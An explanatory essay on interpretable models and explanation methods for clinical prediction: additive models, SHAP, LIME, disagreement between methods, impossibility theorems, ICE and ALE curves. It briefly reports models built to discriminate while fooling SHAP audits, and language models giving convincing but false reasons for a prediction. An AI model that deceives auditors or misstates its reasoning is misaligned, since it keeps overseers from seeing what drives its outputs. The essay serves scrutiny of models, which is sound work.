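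*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) puts that last idea to use. Its method finds a set of GAMs that predict about equally well and lets users pick one with the properties they want, such as a blood pressure curve that never rises. In the paper's examples, meeting such a request changed the other curves only slightly. This is more principled than redrawing a curve by hand, since the data still support the result. It wouldn't help much with asthma, however, because if the pattern is strong in the records, few models that fit them well will lack it.

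Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. This still allows a black box that performs better. The 1990s networks, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for the interpretable model, would have been allowed unless someone had developed a better interpretable model. The effect of her proposal therefore depends largely on how often interpretable models perform as well as black boxes.

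### Does accuracy suffer?

Interpretable models are often less accurate than black boxes if "interpretable" means logistic regression, but letting covariates have curved effects closes most of the gap. The table compares AUCs from two studies. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) predicted which patients leaving intensive care would return or die within three days. Boosted trees, a black box made of many decision trees, are usually a strong competitor on this kind of data.

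| Prediction | Logistic regression | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Return to intensive care or death, Münster | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| The same, retrained on US records | not tested | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The differences between the last two columns are too small to matter much, and in Münster the difference was smaller than the margins of error. The Münster result is more striking because the additive model had 67 curves, while the boosted trees used 1,423 covariates. But people who favoured additive models wrote both papers, and they may have put more effort into tuning those models.

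Broader comparisons have found similar results. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed studies that tested both kinds of model on real tabular data from many fields. They conclude that GAMs perform well, particularly on smaller datasets, and often lose only a little performance compared with neural networks. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug research tasks, in which combinations of many trees were only slightly more accurate than single trees and rule lists.

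The amount of training data can reverse the ranking of prediction methods. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write and revise a short program of readable if-then rules, using statistics from the training data and general medical knowledge. They compared it with ten other methods on two tasks, including predicting depression from blood tests. With only 10 or 50 training patients, the rules did best on both tasks. As the number grew towards 3,000, several statistical and neural methods overtook them. The rules did better with few patients because they also drew on medical knowledge. CORELS, an older method that learns readable rules purely from data, did much worse with 10 patients.

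The tabular foundation models mentioned earlier are the newest competitors. TabPFN is one of the best known. A hospital gives it the records of past patients together with the new patient's, and it returns a prediction without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) says that researchers still understand very little about how these models arrive at their predictions, although it found that the right answer can be read from the network's layers before the final one.

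It is unclear whether tabular foundation models are accurate enough to justify using them when nobody sees how they use a covariate. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored 0.854 on average over 49 datasets from various fields, against 0.828 for XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees. The medical results are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on small, widely used datasets about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer. But on two large collections of intensive care records, which are the data most like what a hospital would use, it scored lower than XGBoost, with 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other.

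These two studies compare one black box with another. *RAD-TFM* (2026) does include logistic regression, which scored 0.780 to TabPFN's 0.852 on one set of heart-scan measurements and 0.928 to 0.935 on another. A direct comparison between a tabular foundation model and a good additive model on hospital records is still missing. I expect the gap to be small, because additive models have performed roughly as well as boosted trees, and TabPFN scores within a few hundredths of boosted trees, above or below. But that is a guess from separate studies on different patients.

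*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models (GAMs) do worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many covariates. If a high BUN were dangerous only in old patients with low blood pressure and a fever, a model that adds up effects of single covariates and pairs of covariates couldn't fully express it. Such combinations don't seem to have mattered much on the clinical tables above.

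### Images and free text

All of this assumes that each covariate means something by itself, as age does. The brightness of one pixel in a chest X-ray doesn't, so even an accurate curve of how risk changes with it would be useless. The same is true of a single word in a doctor's note. Deep neural networks are the usual choice for such images and text, and the argument that a readable model would do just as well is much weaker there.

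One way around this is to turn the image or text into covariates first. The pneumonia records had entries such as "lung collapse", which somebody had read off the X-ray. Wang and colleagues' sepsis model had 83 covariates that each recorded whether a word like "fever" or "fall" appeared in the description of why the child came in. The resulting model is readable, but it can't use anything the conversion leaves out, and a simple word check might not distinguish "fever" from "no fever". Hegselmann and colleagues left out clinical notes altogether because their quality varied so much. They also had to reduce series of measurements, such as heart rate over 24 hours, to medians, ranges and trends. That doesn't seem to have hurt performance, since a neural network that used the full series did worse, with an AUC of 0.59.

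Another way is to build a network that explains its predictions by example. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* describes networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts they have learned, and base the prediction on the similarities. A radiologist can then see which earlier case the network matched to the new image. But she still has to trust the network's measure of similarity, so she learns much less than she would from seeing a curve.

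### Would anyone notice a subtler mistake?

The asthma problem was easy to notice because asthma is a yes-or-no covariate and every doctor knows it is bad for the lungs. The 1990s project noticed it but missed chest pain and chronic lung disease, even though it was using logistic regression, whose weights anyone could have read. If the weights for those two conditions were also negative, the evidence went unnoticed for about twenty years.

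Caruana says in the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its purpose. This is his impression from long experience, not a count, but if he is roughly right, finding one error is little evidence of how many are left.

In a study by Hegselmann and colleagues, two senior physicians and the model's developer checked all 85 of the model's terms for problems, which took four hours, or about three minutes per term. They found problems with 33 and removed 18. Removing those 18 raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.68. Most of that gain probably came from dropping the pair terms, since the model had also scored 0.68 before it included them.

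Some of the problems they caught were far from obvious. Five curves dealt with a blood-clotting test, and the histograms beside them showed that the hospital had changed how it did the test in 2019, so the curves no longer applied. Finding this took knowledge of the hospital that no textbook contains, and a display that prompted them to look.

But the most common complaint was that the team couldn't work out what a term meant. They said this about 17 terms, including all five pair terms, which had been the most important in the model. Doctors don't usually think about how age combines with the variability of a patient's acid-base balance over three days. Seven of the 17 stayed in the model. So did the curve for age, which had a peak at 60 that nobody could explain.

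The team also noticed that they tended to invent explanations for a curve without clear evidence, and that the harder a curve was to interpret, the more they trusted that the algorithm had found something real. Both habits make errors harder to find, because they lead doctors to accept curves they should question. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have removed different terms. We also can't know what this team missed, because nobody had planted errors for them to find.

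Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that EBMs and similar models produce curves and surfaces so jagged that nobody can check them against medical knowledge, so being able to draw them isn't enough. His alternative limits each pair term to a simple, smooth hill shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs but a little less accurate than GAMs with pair terms. However, when Caruana and colleagues tried smoother curves on the pneumonia data, they lost both accuracy and detail, including the jumps at 67 and 86 that had raised interesting questions.

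Experiments with users don't settle whether readable models help people find mistakes. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which people answered questions about a model more accurately with a GAM than with SHAP. But *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people in which those who could see inside a model were worse at noticing its big mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. These participants were judging single predictions and weren't doctors vetting a model for a hospital, but the results are a reason not to assume that people will notice whatever they can see.

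Large models are harder to check. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting returns to hospital had over 4,000 terms. At three minutes each, checking them all would take more than 200 hours. The researchers instead looked at the six terms that contributed most for each of three patients. That may well help a doctor understand those patients, but it is a poor way to find another misleading term like the one for asthma, which could be any of the thousands that nobody examined.

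In the same interview, Caruana says that many clinicians never want to see the model. They want a red, yellow or green light, and would click for more only if the model's output strongly conflicted with what they were about to do. Doctors would then miss a wrong term that supported their own mistake, so the people who most need to read the curves are those who vet the model before the hospital starts using it.

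## Why did this patient get this prediction?

A random forest has no curves for a doctor to read, so the Sepsis ImmunoScore's display uses SHAP. SHAP is a feature attribution method, which means it divides a prediction into positive and negative shares, one for each covariate. LIME, the best-known alternative, is much less common in medical research and appeared in only 8 of the 76 studies that Caterson and colleagues reviewed.

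### Shapley values

SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the covariates and the winnings are the prediction. In a model with n covariates, the Shapley value of covariate i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of covariates that leaves out i. |S| is the number of covariates in the set, and v(S) is the prediction we would make if we knew only those covariates. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when we also learn covariate i.

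The formula is easier to understand if you imagine learning the patient's covariates one at a time. You pick an order and note how much the prediction changes when you learn covariate i. You repeat this for every possible order and average the changes. The first bracket in the formula is the fraction of orders in which exactly the covariates in S come before i.

The order matters whenever the effect of one covariate depends on the others. In the invented pneumonia model this happens on the probability scale. Suppose the hospital's patients have an average age of 60 and an average BUN of 25, and 10% of them have asthma. If we fill in whatever we don't know with these averages, Patient A's BUN of 40 adds a different amount to the risk each time:

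| What we know before BUN | Risk before | Risk after | Added by BUN (points) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2% | 6.4% | 2.2 | 1/3 |
| Age | 6.7% | 10.2% | 3.4 | 1/6 |
| Asthma | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.1 | 1/6 |
| Age and asthma | 3.4% | 5.2% | 1.8 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 2.1 percentage points. (The differences come from unrounded risks.)

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) set out the mathematical case for dividing a prediction this way. Shapley values are the only shares that add up to the total and obey three rules. Covariates that always add the same amount get equal shares (symmetry), a covariate that never adds anything gets zero (dummy), and a covariate's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each (additivity). Additivity is the hardest to justify. Kumar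 and colleagues quote game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient", and without it other divisions are possible.

### How SHAP estimates them

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which defines v(S) as the model's expected prediction given the covariates in S. Computing v(S) for every set quickly becomes impractical, because each extra covariate doubles the number of sets. The ImmunoScore's 22 covariates would give about 4.2 million sets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of covariates grows.

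One shortcut is to sample. The program tries some of the possible orders and fills in the unknown covariates with values from patients in the training data. Lundberg and Lee's own shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is a regression. The program switches sets of covariates "on" (the patient's value) or "off" (values from other patients), records the predictions, and fits a weighted sum to them. They prove that the regression's coefficients are the Shapley values if each set has this weight:

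(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. Faster methods for decision trees use the structure of the trees. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* used one to get exact values for a model of surgical risk.

### Patient A by hand

None of this is necessary for a weighted sum with independent covariates. Lundberg and Lee show that each share is then the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. On the log-odds scale, Patient A's explanation is:

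| | Calculation | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (average prediction) | −6.8 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.03 × 25 − 0.8 × 0.1 | −3.13 |
| Age | 0.05 × (70 − 60) | +0.50 |
| BUN | 0.03 × (40 − 25) | +0.45 |
| Asthma | −0.8 × (1 − 0.1) | −0.72 |
| Patient A's prediction | | −2.90 |

A clinician learns that Patient A's age and BUN are above average, that both raise the predicted risk, and that asthma cancels about three-quarters of the increase. Asthma makes the largest contribution, and it should surprise her that it lowers the predicted risk. If the model were a black box, this might be her only clue that it treats asthma as protective.

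She can't tell from the shares whether asthma protects patients or intensive care did. Yet most of the publications that Caterson and colleagues reviewed emphasised causal reasoning as the reason for using explanation methods.

The asthma share also differs slightly from the effect of having asthma. Without asthma, Patient A's log-odds would be 0.8 higher, not 0.72, because SHAP compares the patient with an average that already includes some people with asthma. For the same reason, Patient B gets +0.08 for not having asthma, which might puzzle a doctor who sees asthma listed for a patient who doesn't have it.

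### How LIME works

LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program generates many variations on the patient, asks the black box for a prediction for each, and gives more weight to variations that resemble the patient. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

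L is the weighted squared difference between the predictions of the black box f and those of g. The weight πₓ shrinks with distance from patient x, and Ω penalizes complexity, for example by limiting how many covariates g may use. The explanation is the coefficients of g.

If we apply this idea to Patient A's probability of death and use only very close variations, the slope for BUN is about 0.15 percentage points per mg/dL. This slope is a good guide to small changes, but it underestimates the effect of larger ones. At a BUN of 60, the straight line gives 8.2% and the model gives 9.1%. At a BUN of 80, the line gives 11.1% and the model gives 15.4%.

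Ribeiro and colleagues show how an explanation like this can expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers of 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. They also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A doctor would immediately spot a model relying on that number if "patient ID" appeared in the explanation.

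LIME's weakness is that someone has to decide which cases count as near the patient. Lundberg and Lee note that users choose the weights by rule of thumb, so the shares need not add up to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's predictions are highly nonlinear even close to the patient, no linear approximation will describe them faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the approximation fits and showing the user the result.

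### Compared with whom?

SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the explanation. If we compare Patient A only with other patients who have asthma, asthma's share is zero. If we compare Patient A with Patient B, who is also 70, age's share is zero instead.

All of these are correct answers to different questions. Kumar and colleagues point out that the usual SHAP display explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction, and there may be no patient whose prediction is the average. A doctor deciding whether to admit Patient A is more likely to wonder why the risk is below 10%. Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, propose choosing the comparison group explicitly. That would help, but the doctor or the software would still have to choose the right group.

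### Correlated covariates

Patient A's calculation assumed that the covariates were independent. Real covariates rarely are, and when they're dependent, SHAP needs a rule for filling in the ones we don't know. Suppose the hospital's records also list inhaler prescriptions, which the model doesn't use.

The conditional version of SHAP fills in the unknown covariates from patients who resemble Patient A on the known ones. Patients with inhalers often have asthma, and learning that Patient A has an inhaler lowers the expected prediction, so the inhaler gets a negative share. The interventional version fills in the unknown covariates without regard to the known ones, and the inhaler gets a share of zero.

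Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute about whether an explanation should credit a covariate that the model never uses. Merrick and Taly think doing so is paradoxical. Adler and colleagues want to detect this indirect influence because it can reveal that a model is using a stand-in for something it shouldn't use, such as race. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because both options have serious problems.

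The interventional version runs the model on patients who couldn't exist. If a model takes height, weight and body mass index, the program will change the weight and leave the body mass index alone. The training data included no such patient, so the model's prediction may be meaningless, but it still affects the explanation. Slack and colleagues exploited this to build models that discriminated against real people but not in the unrealistic cases that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

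The conditional version depends on which covariates are listed, even if the predictions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues prove this by adding an exact copy of a covariate. Suppose the hospital lists BUN twice, once in mg/dL and once in mmol/litre. On the probability scale used earlier, BUN's share was 2.1 percentage points. With BUN listed twice, each copy gets 1.1, age's share rises from 2.3 to 2.5, and asthma's goes from −3.4 to −3.7, although the patient and the prediction are the same.

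Hospitals can't always easily tell which version of SHAP they have. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but Kernel SHAP assumes the features are independent to reduce computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that Kernel SHAP is interventional by default.

Frye and colleagues suggest fixing the conditional version by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. The copy of BUN would then get no credit. But this requires knowing which covariates cause which, and Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to that knowledge a significant limitation.

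A covariate can also get a share without being related to the outcome. Suppose one of the hospital's laboratory machines reads BUN too high. The machine used is unrelated to who dies, but a model could use that information to correct the BUN reading. Statisticians call such a covariate a suppressor, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP and LIME among the many methods that give suppressors weight. This seems fair if the explanation only has to be true of the model, which does use the machine, but it would mislead a doctor who read the list as risk factors.

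### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The data scientists cared whether the methods picked the same top covariates, in the same order and with the same signs. Most didn't care whether the numbers matched, because the methods use different scales.

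The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets, none of them medical. One was COMPAS, which has seven covariates about criminal defendants. They trained a neural network on it and compared how the methods ranked the covariates. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so the covariates near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 covariates, and seemed to increase with the complexity of the model. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

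Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Even the invented model produces three different lists for Patient A:

| | Slope | Slope × patient's value | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.05 per year | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| BUN | 0.03 per mg/dL | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Asthma | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.72 |

Asthma ranks first in two of the columns and last in the other, although every number correctly describes the model. Krishna and colleagues found that methods that report slopes agreed consistently with each other and disagreed with methods that multiply the slope by the covariate's value.

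Users may not know which question a method answers. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to a second group of researchers and engineers. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. When they did choose an explanation, it was often the one from Kernel SHAP.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This removes the conflict, but two methods that agree can both be misleading. A hospital would also have to change its model to suit the explanations.

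Retraining a model can change its explanations even when the explanation method stays the same. *Signal or noise?* compared neural networks that read electrocardiograms and differed only in the random numbers used in training. All performed well, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report a similar problem with tabular data. If two covariates are strongly correlated, one trained model may rely mostly on the first and the next mostly on the second, which reverses their order in SHAP's overall ranking. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This is a preprint by three independent researchers, so the 68% needs confirmation. Averaging is sensible for studying which covariates matter in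 the data, but a doctor wants to know about the one model that produced the patient's score.

### Reading an attribution as a what-if answer

In the invented model, more BUN always means more risk, so a doctor who sees "BUN: +0.45" would be right to conclude that Patient A's risk would rise if BUN rose. A doctor could easily draw the same conclusion from other models, where it can be wrong. *Forecasting adverse surgical events* encourages this conclusion by saying that a positive attribution means the covariate "generally increases the output of the model".

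Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of x for that person is +2. But that person is at the top of the curve, so any change in x, up or down, would lower the output. Medical curves often bend like this, as the heart rate curve did in the pneumonia data.

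Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem is about methods that are both complete and linear:

- **Complete** means that the shares add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- **Linear** means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each covariate, each covariate gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

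SHAP is both, and so is Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether the predicted risk rises or falls as BUN moves between 35 and 45, with everything else fixed. The theorem has two conditions:

- **The covariate.** BUN must be able to take every value in some interval that contains the range from 35 to 45 and extends past it at both ends. The baseline must give some probability to values that are in this interval but outside the range.
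- **The model class.** The models that the hospital might have trained must include a rich enough variety. For each behaviour the doctor wants to tell apart, the class must contain every model that follows it for BUN between 35 and 45, whatever the other covariates are, and that is a continuous function made of two linear pieces everywhere else. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

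Now take any rule for deciding between "rises" and "falls" from the attribution alone. Let its sensitivity be the probability that it detects a fall when the risk falls, and its specificity the probability that it answers "rises" when the risk rises, each for the worst-case model in the class. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity. A rule with 90% sensitivity can have at most 10% specificity. You could match that by ignoring the attribution and answering "falls" at random nine times out of ten.

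The proof is easiest to see with one covariate. Suppose a model uses only BUN, predicts log-odds of −2.5 at a BUN of 40, and predicts −2.95 on average. The SHAP value is the difference, +0.45. Any other BUN-only model with the same prediction at 40 and the same average has the same SHAP value, whether its predictions rise or fall as BUN increases past 40. If reversing the curve near 40 changes the average, you can restore it by changing the predictions for patients whose BUN is far from 40. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a change is always possible under their conditions, so for every attribution and every behaviour near the patient, some model in the class has both.

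### How far does the theorem reach?

The invented model is exempt because it is linear on the log-odds scale and SHAP gets the direction right. Yes-or-no covariates such as asthma are also exempt because they have no interval of values. Random forests are strictly exempt too, since their predictions change in steps and can't follow sloping lines, but the one-covariate argument works just as well with steps, so their exemption offers little reassurance.

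Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem as stated doesn't seem to cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The inference is still unsafe. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a covariate relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of exactly zero, while an irrelevant one can have a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that with yes-or-no covariates, an irrelevant covariate can even have a larger value than a relevant one. A covariate is "relevant" here if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary conditions.

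The theorem is about the worst case, and SHAP may do better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images. They then checked whether the attributions could predict how a network's prediction changed when a covariate moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on the tables, though not reliably, and no method did well on the images. The tables were about subjects such as wine, chess and credit, so hospital data might give different results. If a model's curves mostly rise or mostly fall, as the one for age did in the pneumonia data, the sign of a SHAP value will often be a good guide.

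A better defence is that SHAP was designed to divide up a prediction, and does so correctly. Caraker and colleagues make this point when they say their impossibility result is not a criticism of SHAP's calculations. On this view, the mistake is to read "+0.45" as a forecast of what would happen if BUN changed. That is fair, but it makes SHAP less useful to clinicians, who need to decide what to do next. The mistake is also easy for a busy doctor to make, since a bar labelled "BUN" that points towards higher risk looks very much like advice to lower BUN.

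Some researchers have tried to adapt attribution to the what-if question. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, estimate each covariate's average causal effect on the model's output. Because this is an average over patients, it may not hold for an individual patient. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) starts from a patient's current values and a chosen alternative that would get a different prediction, then divides the change in prediction among the covariates that differ. It breaks the move between the two into small steps, so it doesn't automatically split the joint effect of two covariates equally. This answers a more useful question than a comparison with the average patient, but it requires finding the alternative first.

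Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler method of changing the covariate and running the model again. This can take many runs if the question is broad. They calculate that, when checking whether a model responds to any of ten covariates, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful response over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. A doctor's question is usually much narrower. The hospital's software needs just one more run to find out what the model would predict if Patient A's BUN were 60.

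## What would the model predict if a covariate were different?

The table shows what the invented model predicts for Patient A with a higher BUN, without asthma, and with both changes:

| | BUN 40 | BUN 60 |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma (Patient A) | 5.2%, sent home | 9.1%, sent home |
| Without asthma | 10.9%, admitted | 18.2%, admitted |

The rise in BUN alone doesn't change the decision, but removing asthma changes it to admission. A doctor who saw this would have good reason to doubt the model, because healthier lungs shouldn't be a reason to admit a patient. This test doesn't require seeing the −0.8, so it works equally well on a random forest.

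The clinician would have to think of asking about asthma, but software could switch each yes-or-no covariate in turn and flag any switch that changes the decision. For a model with 46 covariates, like Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, this takes at most 46 extra runs per patient.

### One patient's curve

Trying many values of a covariate instead of one gives a curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named this an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For patient i it is:

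ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

Here f is the model, v is the value we are trying for one covariate, and rᵢ is the rest of the patient's covariates, which stay as they are. The table gives four points on the BUN curves of Patients A and B, along with their average:

| BUN | Patient A | Patient B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| 40 | 5.2% | 10.9% | 8.1% |
| 60 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 13.7% |
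| 80 | 15.4% | 28.9% | 22.2% |

The curves spread apart as BUN rises, but they are parallel on the log-odds scale. Goldstein and colleagues use parallel curves to recognise a covariate that doesn't interact with the others, so the spread isn't evidence that the model treats BUN as more dangerous for people without asthma. Anyone looking for interactions needs to check which scale the plot uses.

Only one point on each curve belongs to a real patient, and the rest are guesses about patients who may not exist. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on simulated data in which two covariates were never both positive. The forest's curves kept rising through the region where both were positive, even though it contained no data. Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each patient's actual value on the curve with a dot, so that readers can see where the data stop.

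### The average curve

A hospital committee would rather see one curve than thousands. Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, averages the ICE curves of all n patients:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, rᵢ)

The last column of the table is the partial dependence for a hospital whose only patients are A and B. It crosses the 10% threshold at a BUN of about 48. That is the wrong cut-off for both patients, because Patient B's prediction crosses at 37 and Patient A's at 64.

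The average can also hide an effect completely. In another simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, a covariate raised the outcome steeply for half the cases and lowered it just as steeply for the other half. The partial dependence curve was flat, as though the covariate had no effect.

Goldstein and colleagues modelled the results of a depression trial, using data from 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. Switching treatment made no difference to the predicted symptom score on average, but it changed individual patients' predictions by up to 3 points in either direction, which the researchers describe as highly clinically significant. The model mostly predicted better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones. A doctor who saw only the average would conclude that the model couldn't help them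 choose between the treatments.

### When covariates move together

These methods change BUN and leave everything else alone, which isn't how patients get sicker. The kidneys also clear creatinine, another waste product, so when they fail, both usually rise. Suppose the hospital adds creatinine, in mg/dL, to its model:

log-odds of death = −6.8 + 0.05 × age + 0.01 × BUN + 0.4 × creatinine − 0.8 if the patient has asthma

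If Patient A's creatinine is 2, the predicted risk is still 5.2%. If BUN rises to 60 while creatinine stays at 2, the predicted risk is 6.3%. If creatinine also rises in proportion, to 3, the predicted risk is 9.1%.

Both answers are true of the model. It predicts 6.3% if BUN rises alone, as it can with bleeding in the gut, and something closer to 9.1% if the kidneys are failing. A doctor who is worried about the kidneys but moves only the BUN slider will underestimate how much the prediction would rise.

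Correlated covariates can also hide the asthma problem. Suppose the hospital retrains the original model with wheezing as an extra covariate, and the new model assigns −0.4 each to asthma and wheezing. If Patient A has both, removing asthma alone raises the risk only to 7.6%. The patient still goes home, and the query that exposed the pattern earlier no longer does.

A weighted sum behaves predictably when given an unusual combination of values, but more flexible models may not. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, simulated 200 cases with two covariates that were always nearly equal, and fitted a large decision tree. Calculating partial dependence at a low value of one covariate required combining it with high values of the other. No such cases existed, and the tree's predictions for them were far too high, so the curve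 was wrong. When he repeated a similar experiment with 50 neural networks, many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

### Accumulated local effects

Averaging the predictions for real patients whose BUN is close to the value of interest avoids impossible patients. Apley calls this a marginal plot. But patients with a higher BUN also tend to have higher creatinine, so the curve for BUN includes the effect of creatinine too. In the creatinine model, if the two always rise in the proportion used above and BUN is unrelated to age and asthma, the curve rises by 0.03 per mg/dL of BUN, although BUN's own coefficient is 0.01.

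Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − c

To calculate it for BUN, a program does the following:

1. It divides the range of BUN into intervals, with boundaries z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. Apley chose boundaries that put about the same number of patients in each.
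2. For each of the nₖ patients in interval k, it runs the model at the upper and lower boundaries, keeping the patient's other covariates as they are.
3. It averages the differences within each interval (the inner sum).
4. It adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the one containing v (the outer sum).
5. It subtracts a constant, c, so that the curve averages zero over all patients.

Suppose a patient has a BUN of 42 and the interval runs from 40 to 45. The program runs the model with BUN set to 40 and then to 45, keeping the patient's real creatinine, and both combinations are believable. It never runs the model on this patient with a BUN of 100. In the creatinine model, the ALE curve rises by 0.01 per mg/dL, as it should. In Apley's simulations, ALE curves stayed close to the true effects where partial dependence failed. They are also quicker to compute, because each patient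 needs two runs of the model however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50 runs per patient.

However, ALE is still an average, so it doesn't show how the prediction would change for Patient A. It would also have been flat in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues where opposite effects cancelled out. Different parts of the curve also come from different patients. The part around a BUN of 20 is based mostly on patients with healthy kidneys and the part around 80 mostly on patients with failing ones, so the total rise between them may not apply to any patient.

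ALE is hardest to interpret when covariates are correlated and also interact strongly. In Apley's example, the model multiplies two covariates, x₁ × x₂, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The partial dependence of x₁ is zero everywhere, while its ALE curve is a parabola, ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley doesn't think either is clearly the better summary, and recommends plotting the joint effect of the pair.

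For a doctor with one patient, an ICE curve is the best of the three, provided the software shows which values are realistic and lets her change related covariates together. ALE is a better default for a committee that wants to see a covariate's general effect, but the committee should also look at some individual curves.

### When the covariate is a phrase

A large language model can read a clinical note and return a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons. The note records asthma in a phrase such as "history of asthma" rather than in a column of a table. We can still change that phrase and run the model again to see what it would predict.

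If we delete "history of asthma" but leave an inhaler in the medication list, the prediction may still reflect the asthma, as with the wheezing problem. Language models can also give different answers to the same text, so a single run before the edit and a single run after it may differ by chance.

We can check the model's stated reasons against this result. Suppose the model attributes Patient A's low risk to normal blood pressure, but only deleting the asthma changes the prediction. The explanation is then convincing but false. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning.

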